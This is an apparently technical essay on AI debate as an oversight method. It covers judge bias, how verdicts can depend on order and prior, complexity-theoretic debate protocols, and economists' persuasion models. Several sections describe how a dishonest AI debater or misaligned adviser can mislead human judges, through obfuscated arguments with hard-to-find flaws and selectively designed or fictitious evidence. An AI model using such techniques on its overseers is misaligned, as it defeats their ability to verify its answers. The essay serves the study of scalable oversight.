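In practice, the judge often sees the AI system's answer first. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how people treat evidence they see afterwards. In the study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

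The lists didn't help. Participants answered 73% of questions correctly with them and 74% without them, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for a correct answer. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

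That explanation is reasonable in a single case. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A careful judge who starts at 0.75 should rise to 0.82 if no contradiction turns up and fall to 0.43 if one does, so confidence will rise for 60% of the wrong answers. But the average confidence across all the wrong answers will fall to 0.66. In general, if a judge correctly understands how likely each finding is when the answer is right and when it is wrong, confidence in wrong answers must fall on average. In the experiment it rose, which fits the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Twelve questions are a small sample, though, and specialised questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones for which web searches give misleading results.

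Ten more people did the research without any AI answer. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied far more. Two of them, at 88% and 90%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people this is only suggestive, but seeing the same answer first seems to have made judges more alike without making them more accurate. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a question has one informed answer, unless the judges reached their views independently.

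No group in the experiment saw the AI's answer after doing the research. A direct test of order would randomly assign people to see the answer before or after the research, then compare their final probabilities. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the answer among the remedies from earlier work. They tried another remedy in their first experiment, in which 192 people questioned a weaker model and half of them first read arguments for both options. Those who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer (by 1.07 in log-odds, against 1.60 for the others) and were more accurate when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Neither experiment tested a full debate, for which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports better results for people.

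### Arguments without end

The judge's opinion may also never settle. In a coin example from Rohin Shah, each further argument moves the judge again. A judge who alternates forever between 0.5 and 0.73 has no final verdict, and the result depends on whether the debate stops after round 10 or round 11.

Two results give some protection against opinions that never settle. A logical inductor's prices provably converge, because a trader could exploit prices that didn't. If the price of a claim kept swinging between 50 and 73 cents, the trader could buy low and sell high, making 23 cents on every swing without limit. An ideal Bayesian likewise assigns probability 1 to their own opinion settling as facts come in. Neither result covers people, because people can be exploitable.

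Settling also doesn't guarantee that the target has one answer. Suppose the arguments for a claim have strengths of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on in log-odds, while those against have strengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. The judge starts at a probability of 0.5 and gives each argument its full weight whenever it comes. If the sides take turns, the total approaches $\ln 2$ and the judge settles at 0.67. If the side in favour makes two arguments for each reply, the total approaches $\tfrac{3}{2}\ln 2$ and the judge settles at 0.74. If the side against makes two for each reply, the judge settles at 0.59. The judge eventually hears every argument in all three cases, but the verdict depends on the order in which they come.

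Different allocations of turns can lead to different verdicts because each side's arguments, though ever weaker, have an unlimited total strength. If each argument were half as strong as that side's previous one, the totals would be finite and every allocation would lead to the same verdict. So the test is to continue some debates well past the usual stopping point, with fresh debaters and different allocations of turns, and check whether changes in the verdict shrink quickly and the final verdicts agree.

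### Judges with different priors

Two ideal judges can begin with different priors and see the same evidence. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when their opinions must *merge*. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two judges' probabilities, and measure the distance between them by their largest disagreement about any event:

$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The theorem requires $P$ to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to $Q$, meaning that whenever $Q$ gives an event probability 0, $P$ does too. If both judges see the same growing body of evidence, and it eventually settles every question under discussion, then $P$ gives probability 1 to the distance shrinking to zero. If $Q$ is also absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, both judges expect their opinions to merge.

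QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with two judges, a sceptic and an optimist, watching a coin. Before any flips, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the optimist gives it 0.89. The simulated coin lands heads 65% of the time in the long run. (For a coin with a fixed bias, the guarantee comes from a related theorem.) After 600 flips, both judges give heads a probability of about 0.64 on the next flip. They differ by only about 0.01 on this question, which is probably the one a developer would ask. But $d$, which covers everything they might predict about the whole future sequence, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

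Each condition can fail. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity, which is a demanding condition, is essentially necessary for merging. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart note that two judges can satisfy it when one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. But a judge who gives an event one chance in a million fails it if the other judge gives that event zero probability. Nielsen and Stewart see no rule of rationality that requires judges to start out this compatible.

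With a finite $K$, shared evidence can even increase disagreement between judges. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, one judge gives some claim $G$ a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Both think that a coin is fair and independent of $G$. There is a "match" if either $G$ is true and the coin lands heads, or $G$ is false and it lands tails, so both judges give a match a probability of 0.5. They then see the coin land heads. There is now a match exactly when $G$ is true, so their probabilities for a match move to 0.1 and 0.9. Neither has made a mistake, because they already disagreed about $G$ and the coin's result made that disagreement relevant to whether there is a match.

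Shared evidence can push two people's beliefs further apart, and more evidence may not bring them back together. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, considers two people who are uncertain which economic policy and which immigration policy are best. One gives the liberal option a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the right answers are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both. The first person's probability for the liberal option rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second's falls to 1/4. Danenberg shows that such a split can persist even with unlimited evidence, but only if the evidence can't distinguish the true state of the world from at least one other. If the evidence can distinguish it from every other state, and neither person has ruled anything out in advance, both converge to the truth.

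A developer can't run an endless stream of evidence, but can give the same $K$ in instalments to several judges with different starting views and record the spread in their views after each instalment. If the spread shrinks, the choice of judge matters less. If it stays wide or grows, each judge still has one posterior, but anyone who claims that a protocol reaches "the" informed verdict has to specify which judge's verdict they mean.

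### Questions of value

So far the judge's utility $U$ has stayed fixed while beliefs changed. On questions about what is worth wanting, learning all of $K$ may change $U$ as well. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated a closely related idea, called *full-information accounts* of a person's good.

Peter Railton defends such an account in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full information about his body and circumstances would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. The informed Lonnie acts as an adviser, and what he would want for the actual Lonnie may differ from what he would want for himself.

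David Velleman raises a difficulty for a similar account by Richard Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can be presented as statistics, as a story or as pictures, and these move people differently. The question of what you would want if you vividly grasped the facts therefore has no definite answer until someone chooses a presentation, and the facts don't determine which one to choose. For oversight this is worse than an order effect, because there is no obvious list of presentations to average over.

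David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare two lives properly, the adviser may need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what one life is like may be that the person living it has known nothing else, and an adviser who has already sampled the alternatives can't experience that. Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that absorbing so much information could turn someone into a very different person, whose preferences have no evident authority over the original one. On this view, it is unclear why the actual person should take advice from Railton's adviser.

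Joe Carlsmith brings these problems together in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). A person can be idealised in many ways, which can lead to different values, and no further fact seems to make one way the correct one. Carlsmith still thinks it useful to ask what various idealised selves would say, but holds that the actual person must at some point decide what to make of the answers. Irving and Askell raise a related doubt, quoting the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a human isn't a rational being inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If no such inner being exists, removing the errors may not leave a definite set of preferences.

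These objections apply less to Lonnie's drink than to a choice of career or religion. Learning about dehydration changes Lonnie's beliefs about how to feel better, but not his desire to. To test whether another choice is like his, researchers could inform separate groups by different routes, such as a table of figures, interviews with people who made each choice and a week's trial, and compare their decisions. They could also ask people beforehand whether they would regard a given change in their values as learning something or as being worn down. If the routes produce different decisions, or the process changes people's values in ways they rejected beforehand, more information won't lead to a single answer.

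### Repairs, and where one answer exists

A developer can restrict what the judge sees, for instance by hiding the AI's own answer or banning emotional appeals. Irving and Askell suggest looking for styles of debate that people judge well, and warn that calm, factual statements might not be the best style. Restrictions can make verdicts more stable, but they also change the target. If the rules exclude a kind of argument that carries real evidence, the judge may reliably reach the wrong conclusion.

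If different judges, orders and timetables give probabilities from 0.6 to 0.95, reporting that range is more candid. Nielsen and Stewart distinguish two things such a range could mean. There may be one true probability that the procedure measures imprecisely, in which case more runs should narrow the range, or the judge's opinion may itself be indeterminate. A range can also widen as evidence arrives. In the example of the coin and $G$, it widens from exactly 0.5 to the interval between 0.1 and 0.9, whichever way the coin lands.

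A wide range can still support one decision. With the hospital's utilities, signing is worthwhile only if the probability that the supplier can raise prices alone is below 0.1. The hospital should therefore send the contract back at every value from 0.6 to 0.95, so the decision form of the target has one answer even though the belief form doesn't. If the range were 0.05 to 0.3, the decision would depend on which judge or order the hospital used. In such cases Irving and Askell recommend taking an action that is reasonable on every view, or else delaying to deliberate further, provided that waiting is safe.

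The target is best defined when $K$ settles the question through steps a judge can check, as with a contract clause or a bug in a patch. Competent judges with different priors should then reach nearly the same verdict, and any remaining effect of the order of presentation is an error that more time or a second reader can correct. The target is nearly as well defined when there are many relevant cases, as with default rates, because the data outweigh most differences between priors. For a one-off forecast with thin evidence, each ideal judge has a definite posterior, but these differ between judges, so the target is either a range or the posterior of a specified judge. The choice of a holiday or a medicine can have a clear answer if the person's aims stay the same as they learn. When the question is what those aims should be, the full-information verdict probably has no single value until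 someone chooses how to inform the judge, which is itself a value judgment.

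## Working out what debate converges to

On a well-behaved question, such as what a contract allows, the judge's informed verdict has a single value. Whether debate reaches that verdict depends on what the debaters do once training has made both as good at winning as they can get. Most of the theory comes from computer science, where researchers replace the human judge with a program, or with a person who answers only small questions, and work out which answers win when both sides play well.

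### The game and its tree

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns arguing, up to a limit. The game is *zero-sum* because only one of them can win. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and neither has to defend an answer that seems likely to lose. Debates are only necessary in training, and afterwards the developer can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

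We can find the best play by working backwards through the tree of possible exchanges. We label the end of each branch with the debater the judge would pick, then go back one move at a time. A position where Alice speaks is a win for her if at least one of her possible statements leads to a win, and a position where Bob speaks is a win for her only if every possible reply leads to one. The label that reaches the start is the judge's *verdict on the whole tree*. Two perfect debaters would play as if they had searched the whole tree, so the single path they take would end in the same verdict.

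The hope that honest answers win debates depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to tell whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Questions that ideal debaters can settle

Computer scientists sort questions by what it takes to answer them. The class P holds the questions that a program can answer in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP holds those where a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if given the right proof. Whether a number has a factor below some limit is in NP, because a program can check a proposed factor with one division. PSPACE holds the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is which side wins a game of Go with a limit on turns if both play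 perfectly. Each class includes the one before it.

A judge that is a polynomial-time program can answer questions in P on its own. With one AI system supplying answers and proofs, it can also answer questions in NP. Adding a second system that replies extends the range further, because Alice then needs a statement that survives every reply, and longer exchanges extend it again. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches all of PSPACE. For any question in that class, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom best play gives the right answer.

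Debaters can settle a claim about a long computation by repeatedly cutting the computation in half. Say Alice claims that a program will output "yes" after $2^{100}$ steps. Nobody can replay that many steps, but the program's memory is small enough to write down. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If the claimed output is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob chooses a half, Alice states what the memory contains in the middle of it, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Debates of this length can't settle anything beyond PSPACE, because a program could explore every possible debate one branch at a time, reusing the same memory.

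The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Adding eight numbers

A sum shows the same method on a small scale. The numbers 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 7 and 6 add up to 43, but the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Alice claims the total is 45.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's two parts | Judge's addition | Result |
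|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight make 45 | 17 and 28 | 17 + 28 = 45 | Bob challenges the second half |
| 2 | 9, 4, 7 and 6 make 28 | 13 and 15 | 13 + 15 = 28 | Bob challenges the last pair |
| 3 | 7 and 6 make 15 | none | 7 + 6 = 13 | Alice loses |

The judge does three additions. Showing all the working takes seven: four for the pairs, two for the fours and one for the total. The difference grows quickly. For 1,048,576 numbers, the judge does 20 additions instead of more than a million.

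The judge never checks that the first four numbers make 17, and accepts it only because Bob didn't challenge it. Alice's defeat shows that the total isn't 45, but not that it is 43. Through training, she learns that 45 loses and that the right total, 43, wins, because every part of an honest argument for 43 survives a challenge.

### When one path can stand for the tree

Halving works for sums because a wrong total always leads to a wrong half, and eventually to a wrong pair that the judge can check. Some false claims contain no single step that the judge can see is wrong. Irving and colleagues give the example of simulations with random noise. Suppose Alice forecasts a shop's sales by simulating 30 days of demand, but chooses a poor day every time instead of drawing at random. If one day in five is that poor, no single day looks wrong, yet the chance of 30 in a row is about one in $10^{21}$.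 Bob may be able to point to a statistic that exposes the cheating, but Irving and colleagues doubt that one always exists.

The judge must also evaluate the last step as they would if they had seen everything else. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might end with one inference about terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues think a person could sometimes check the inference's logical form, but they leave open whether people can do this reliably.

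Finally, Bob must be able to find the error. Suppose Alice says 43, and the judge thinks there is a 0.5 chance that this is wrong, in which case the mistake is in exactly one of the four pairs. Bob's challenges lead down to one pair, which turns out to be correct. If Bob always finds a mistake when there is one, the judge's probability of a mistake should fall to 0. If Bob chooses at random, it should fall only to 0.43, because he would miss a mistake three times in four. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the judge can't know what to conclude from it without knowing how good Bob is at finding mistakes.

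### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, so the other debater may often be unable to find it. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one to challenge could factor the number. Splitting the range further repeats the problem. Barnes and Christiano think a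 judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, since factoring is famously hard. The physics arguments were more troubling because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and these arguments looked just like honest ones.

To build one, the debater supports the answer with a relevant subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong, then supports that subclaim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has a collection of false premises that are easy to argue from.

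The judge then has little evidence to decide on. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and there is a 0.5 chance that exactly one is false. If neither debater knows where the error might be, finding that one step is correct lowers the judge's probability of an error only to 0.49975. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 990 checks, nearly the whole argument. An honest debater with a long argument is in the same position as a dishonest one, because the opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere.

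This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantee. Barnes and Christiano argue that when the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can flip coins. They also think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system may likewise know things from having seen many examples, without being able to give such an argument. If the evidence set $K$ is everything the system knows, debate may leave out this knowledge.

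### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids hidden flaws by having Alice write out every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge, instead of splitting the argument up during the debate. Bob checks the steps and points to a faulty one, which a person then judges. Bob can do this because an honest debater needs only about as much computing as solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, and the method also allows for judgments that vary at random.

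The drawback is the length of the argument. If each claim rests on ten others, six levels deep, Alice must write out a million basic claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a programmer having to document how and why every piece of a large program works before anyone has asked. Documents that already exist in full, such as contracts, seem better suited to this approach, although Alice must still write out the reasoning that connects their clauses.

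### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to splitting the argument, but change Bob's job. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts. These may imply a different probability for the subclaim than the one Bob gave before. If Alice was right about the direction of the difference, she gains in proportion to its size, and if she was wrong, she loses. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

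Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 0.1 chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and Alice earns little. If she hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. He finds them by playing repeatedly against a copy of Alice and adjusting his probabilities. The computation this takes grows with the number $q$ of subclaims, by a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

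The price is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every step a little. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a version with random errors, and $M$ the rule that combines them into an answer to the main question. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

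$$P[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If a claim is true only when all ten of its subclaims are, $\rho$ is 10, because a 0.01 chance of error in each can add up to 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in 2026, after finding that the earlier one had led to an error in their main theorem.

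The corrected theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can guarantee herself a positive expected reward against any estimator. If Alice is dishonest, some estimator limits her average reward, even when her argument is unstable. It follows that in a *Stackelberg equilibrium* where Alice commits to a strategy first and the other player responds as well as possible, she answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly (this $\epsilon$ is a separate error allowance).

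Guaranteeing 95% correct answers with $\rho = 4$ and three levels of subclaims requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim, and have a stable argument, on all but about one question in 25,600. Without a stable argument, Alice can lose while telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol therefore removes the incentive to hide flaws, but it also excludes some honest arguments that debate was supposed to make usable.

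### Catching errors by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how few of them would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

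Their example is a claim that holds if most of the research papers on a subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, at least 50 must meet that condition. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least about a one in four chance of catching a wrong one by picking at random. If she says that exactly 50 do, a single bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have only a one in 50 chance of catching it. The sensitivity $\rho$ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

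After $d$ levels, a false claim loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 papers at each of three levels and $\rho = 4$, there are 970,299 basic claims, but each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie. About 290 runs are enough for a 99% chance of catching it. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are wrong. The guarantee also holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

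Li and colleagues also show that such protocols can't do much better than this. They treat human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can ask it questions but can't inspect how it works. Under that assumption, any protocol that checks an argument of sensitivity $\rho$ and depth $d$ needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments. Some ordinary claims have high sensitivity. For example, "None of these 3,000 files contains a back door" requires every file to be clean, so $\rho$ is 3,000. Unless Alice found a different argument, the protocol would reject the claim even if it were true.

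If Bob only has to calculate and sample, he may not be needed at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note that debate assumes two equally able systems, proper incentives and at least one truthful debater, which may not be realistic. They show that a judge can check a single system if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments behind it. If it would survive errors in 5% of them, the number of spot checks is about 20, multiplied by factors that depend on the protocol. Their method starts from a complete description of the computation, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break the claim down during the debate. Stable arguments therefore make debate easier but weaken the case for a second debater.

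### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) instead count how many bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. They call the minimum *debate query complexity*. Alice writes out every step of a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob names one gate where her output doesn't follow from the inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes about $\log_2 m$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates, and then reads three more bits to check that gate.

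With this method they prove that the questions debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge must read grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra help for each question length. No protocol can do much better when every bit of the question matters. If a judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each in light of the earlier ones, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ positions the judge could ever read, so if the question is longer than that, some part of it could never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose randomly doesn't help much.

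Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries for a million-bit question at about 20, which is close to the minimum. For a computation with $10^{12}$ gates, their formula gives about 43, which is still very small.

These figures are consistent with the $\rho^d$ judgments in Li and colleagues' result. In the query count, Bob has unlimited computing power and already knows where the error is, so the judge only has to read where he points. Li and colleagues count the human judgments that Bob and the judge together need to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether short checks are still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a person with values to consult.

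### Whether training finds the right answers

Even if honesty is the winning strategy, the debaters have to learn it. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies a more basic difficulty: the debaters don't know the judge's rule. They see only a verdict on each debate, never the correct answer. In one of its examples, the same question comes up repeatedly, with a true answer of 0 or 1. Alice can use either of two arguments. After one, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says. After the other, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Alice keeps the same answer and argument as long as they win.

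If Bob repeats Alice's answer, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The judge then approves of her answer every time, so she never has a reason to change. Bob's seemingly absurd behaviour still satisfies the usual objective of losing as few debates as possible in the worst case, because in that case Alice has a true answer and an unanswerable argument every time, and nothing Bob says can help him.

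The paper addresses this by scoring Bob on *regret*, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. Bob then does best by contradicting Alice every time, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before settling on the truth. But in another example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time even when both minimise regret, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. These small constructed cases show that opposition can hinder learning, but not that it usually does.

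Wrong verdicts can lead to a much larger number of mistakes. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that even the best cooperating debaters can't rule out when every verdict is right, assuming they don't choose at random. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. With $d = 10$ and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, that could mean on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the answers and some are wrong, good methods bring the error rate down towards the share of wrong answers, but in debate the error rate may never fall that far.

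### Truth, verdict or posterior

The theorems differ in what their conclusions are about.

| Result | What the debaters can do | What the conclusion concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Debate reaches PSPACE | Compute without limit | The truth, if the judge is a program chosen for the question; with a human judge, only the verdict on the whole tree |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Work through the full argument | The result of the argument with a human judgment at every step that calls for one |
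| Prover-estimator debate | Compute about as much as each other; Alice can answer every subclaim | The verdict on the whole tree, for most questions |
| Debate by sampling | Calculate how fragile an argument is; an honest Alice can answer every subclaim | The verdict on the whole tree, for each question, with high probability |
| Debate query complexity | Compute without limit | The truth about a precisely defined question |
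| Learnability | Learn the judge's rule from verdicts | How often training misses the verdict on the whole tree |

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the theorems treat a person's judgments as the standard of correctness wherever a person supplies them. They instead study a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, extra checks make false claims less likely to pass, but they also make true claims more likely to be rejected by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim would pass 20 checks in a row only about 67% of the time.

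None of these theorems shows that the judge ends at $P(Y \mid K)$. The estimator's probabilities in prover-estimator debate aren't $P(Y \mid K)$ either, since they only have to be good enough that Alice can't gain from their errors. Economists' models of rival advisers do address the judge's posterior directly.

The verdict on the whole tree can still be a posterior if the debate is about a probability and the tree combines the evidence correctly. The reward must then favor honest probabilities. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time than one who honestly says 98%. They therefore score the debaters with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecast scores about −0.098 on average and the exaggerated one about −0.184.

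The eight numbers could represent how far each of eight independent facts moves the judge's log-odds. Adding their total to the prior log-odds gives the log-odds of the full-information posterior. The debaters could dispute the total by halving, as before, with one extra round to reach a single fact. The judge would then have to weigh only that fact.

Facts that interact don't add up this way. In the lender's forecast, the prior log-odds of default are −2.20. If the two facts are weighed separately, the missed payment adds 1.79 and the seasonal trade subtracts 0.18, which gives a probability of 0.36. The correct probability is 0.2, because seasonal trade subtracts 0.98 for a firm that has missed a payment. Irving and colleagues say their procedure works perfectly when considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not work in general. The debaters could ask the judge how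 much seasonal trade matters given the missed payment, which is easy with two facts. With 50 interacting facts, the judge might have to keep the other 49 in mind to weigh one of them, and would then need to read all the evidence even in a short debate.

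## Working out what rival advisers reveal

Economists study a setting much like debate, in which advisers who want a particular decision choose what evidence a judge sees. The judge in these models is usually an ideal Bayesian, so we can compare the judge's decision directly with the full-information decision.

### One adviser

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far a single adviser can steer such a judge without lying. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, and both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and must report the result in full. The judge knows all this.

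A conclusive investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| Report | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | convict |
| "innocent" | 0 | 40 | 0 | acquit |

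At 0.5 both verdicts are equally good for the judge, and the model assumes that the judge then chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The verdict is right in 70 cases, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Full information would make it right in all 100.

Being more suspicious wouldn't help the judge, who already interprets each report correctly. Bayesian updating requires only that the posteriors average to the prior, as they do here ($0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$). The prosecutor can choose how the posteriors are spread around the prior, and gives as many defendants as possible a posterior just high enough for the judge to convict.

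Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, work out how much a user can gain from one misaligned AI adviser that chooses its best strategy. The user guesses $n$ yes-or-no facts and gets a point for each correct guess, while the AI, which knows all the facts, gets a point each time the user guesses "yes". If $R_0$ is the user's expected score from the prior alone, the AI's best strategy leaves the user with at most $(n + R_0)/2$, which is never more than 1.5 times $R_0$.

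Suppose the facts are the guilt of ten defendants, each with a prior of 0.3. The user expects 7 correct verdicts from the prior alone and would get 10 with full information. If the cases are independent, the user still gets only 7 with the AI's help. If they are related, the general ceiling is 8.5, but the same argument gives a lower ceiling here. Correct verdicts and convictions together can't exceed ten plus the number of guilty defendants, which is 13 on average. An AI that wants convictions can always obtain 5.1 on average by drawing a second, fictitious set of ten defendants from the prior and showing the user both sets without saying which is real. Anyone guilty in either set has at least a 0.5 probability of being guilty, so the user convicts. That leaves at most 7.9 correct verdicts. These figures are upper limits and don't guarantee that the user gains anything, although Yachbes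 and Tardos construct a case with six related facts in which the user scores 39/31 of the prior-only score, a gain of about 26%.

### Adding an opponent

The prosecutor controls which facts come to light at all. In other models, the evidence already exists, and advisers can withhold it but can't forge it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the classic argument for competition in this setting in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

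Suppose a firm wants a loan and a competitor wants the lender to refuse. Both know that the firm has missed a payment and that its trade is seasonal, and either can prove both facts. The lender takes evidence at face value, infers nothing from silence, and lends if the probability of default is below one third. If the lender is about to make a decision that the full evidence doesn't support, one of the two advisers prefers the full-information decision, because there are only two options and the advisers want opposite ones. That adviser can bring it about by proving both facts, since the other can't withdraw evidence. A wrong decision therefore can't be an equilibrium. For example, if the competitor proves the missed payment, the firm proves that its trade is seasonal, and the lender makes the loan.

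The argument guarantees the right decision but not the right belief. If the firm starts by proving that its trade is seasonal, the lender's probability is about 0.085. The competitor has no reason to mention the missed payment, because the lender would still lend at the full-information posterior of 0.2. This is an equilibrium in which the lender makes the full-information decision with a probability that is about 0.115 too low.

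A more sceptical judge sometimes doesn't need the opponent. If the lender knows that every firm can prove whether it has missed a payment, firms with clean records will show them, and the lender can infer that the silent firms have missed one. But this only works if the judge knows what evidence the adviser holds, which is unlikely when the adviser is an AI system that knows far more than the judge. Scepticism also doesn't help against the prosecutor, who hides nothing but has chosen not to find out more.

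A defence lawyer who can commission further investigations does help the judge. The lawyer would order a conclusive test for the 60 defendants at 0.5, and convictions would fall to 30. The prosecutor can gain from further investigation whenever the judge's probability of guilt is above 0 but below 0.5, and the defence can whenever it is at least 0.5 but below 1. One side therefore has a reason to continue until the judge is certain, so every verdict is correct.

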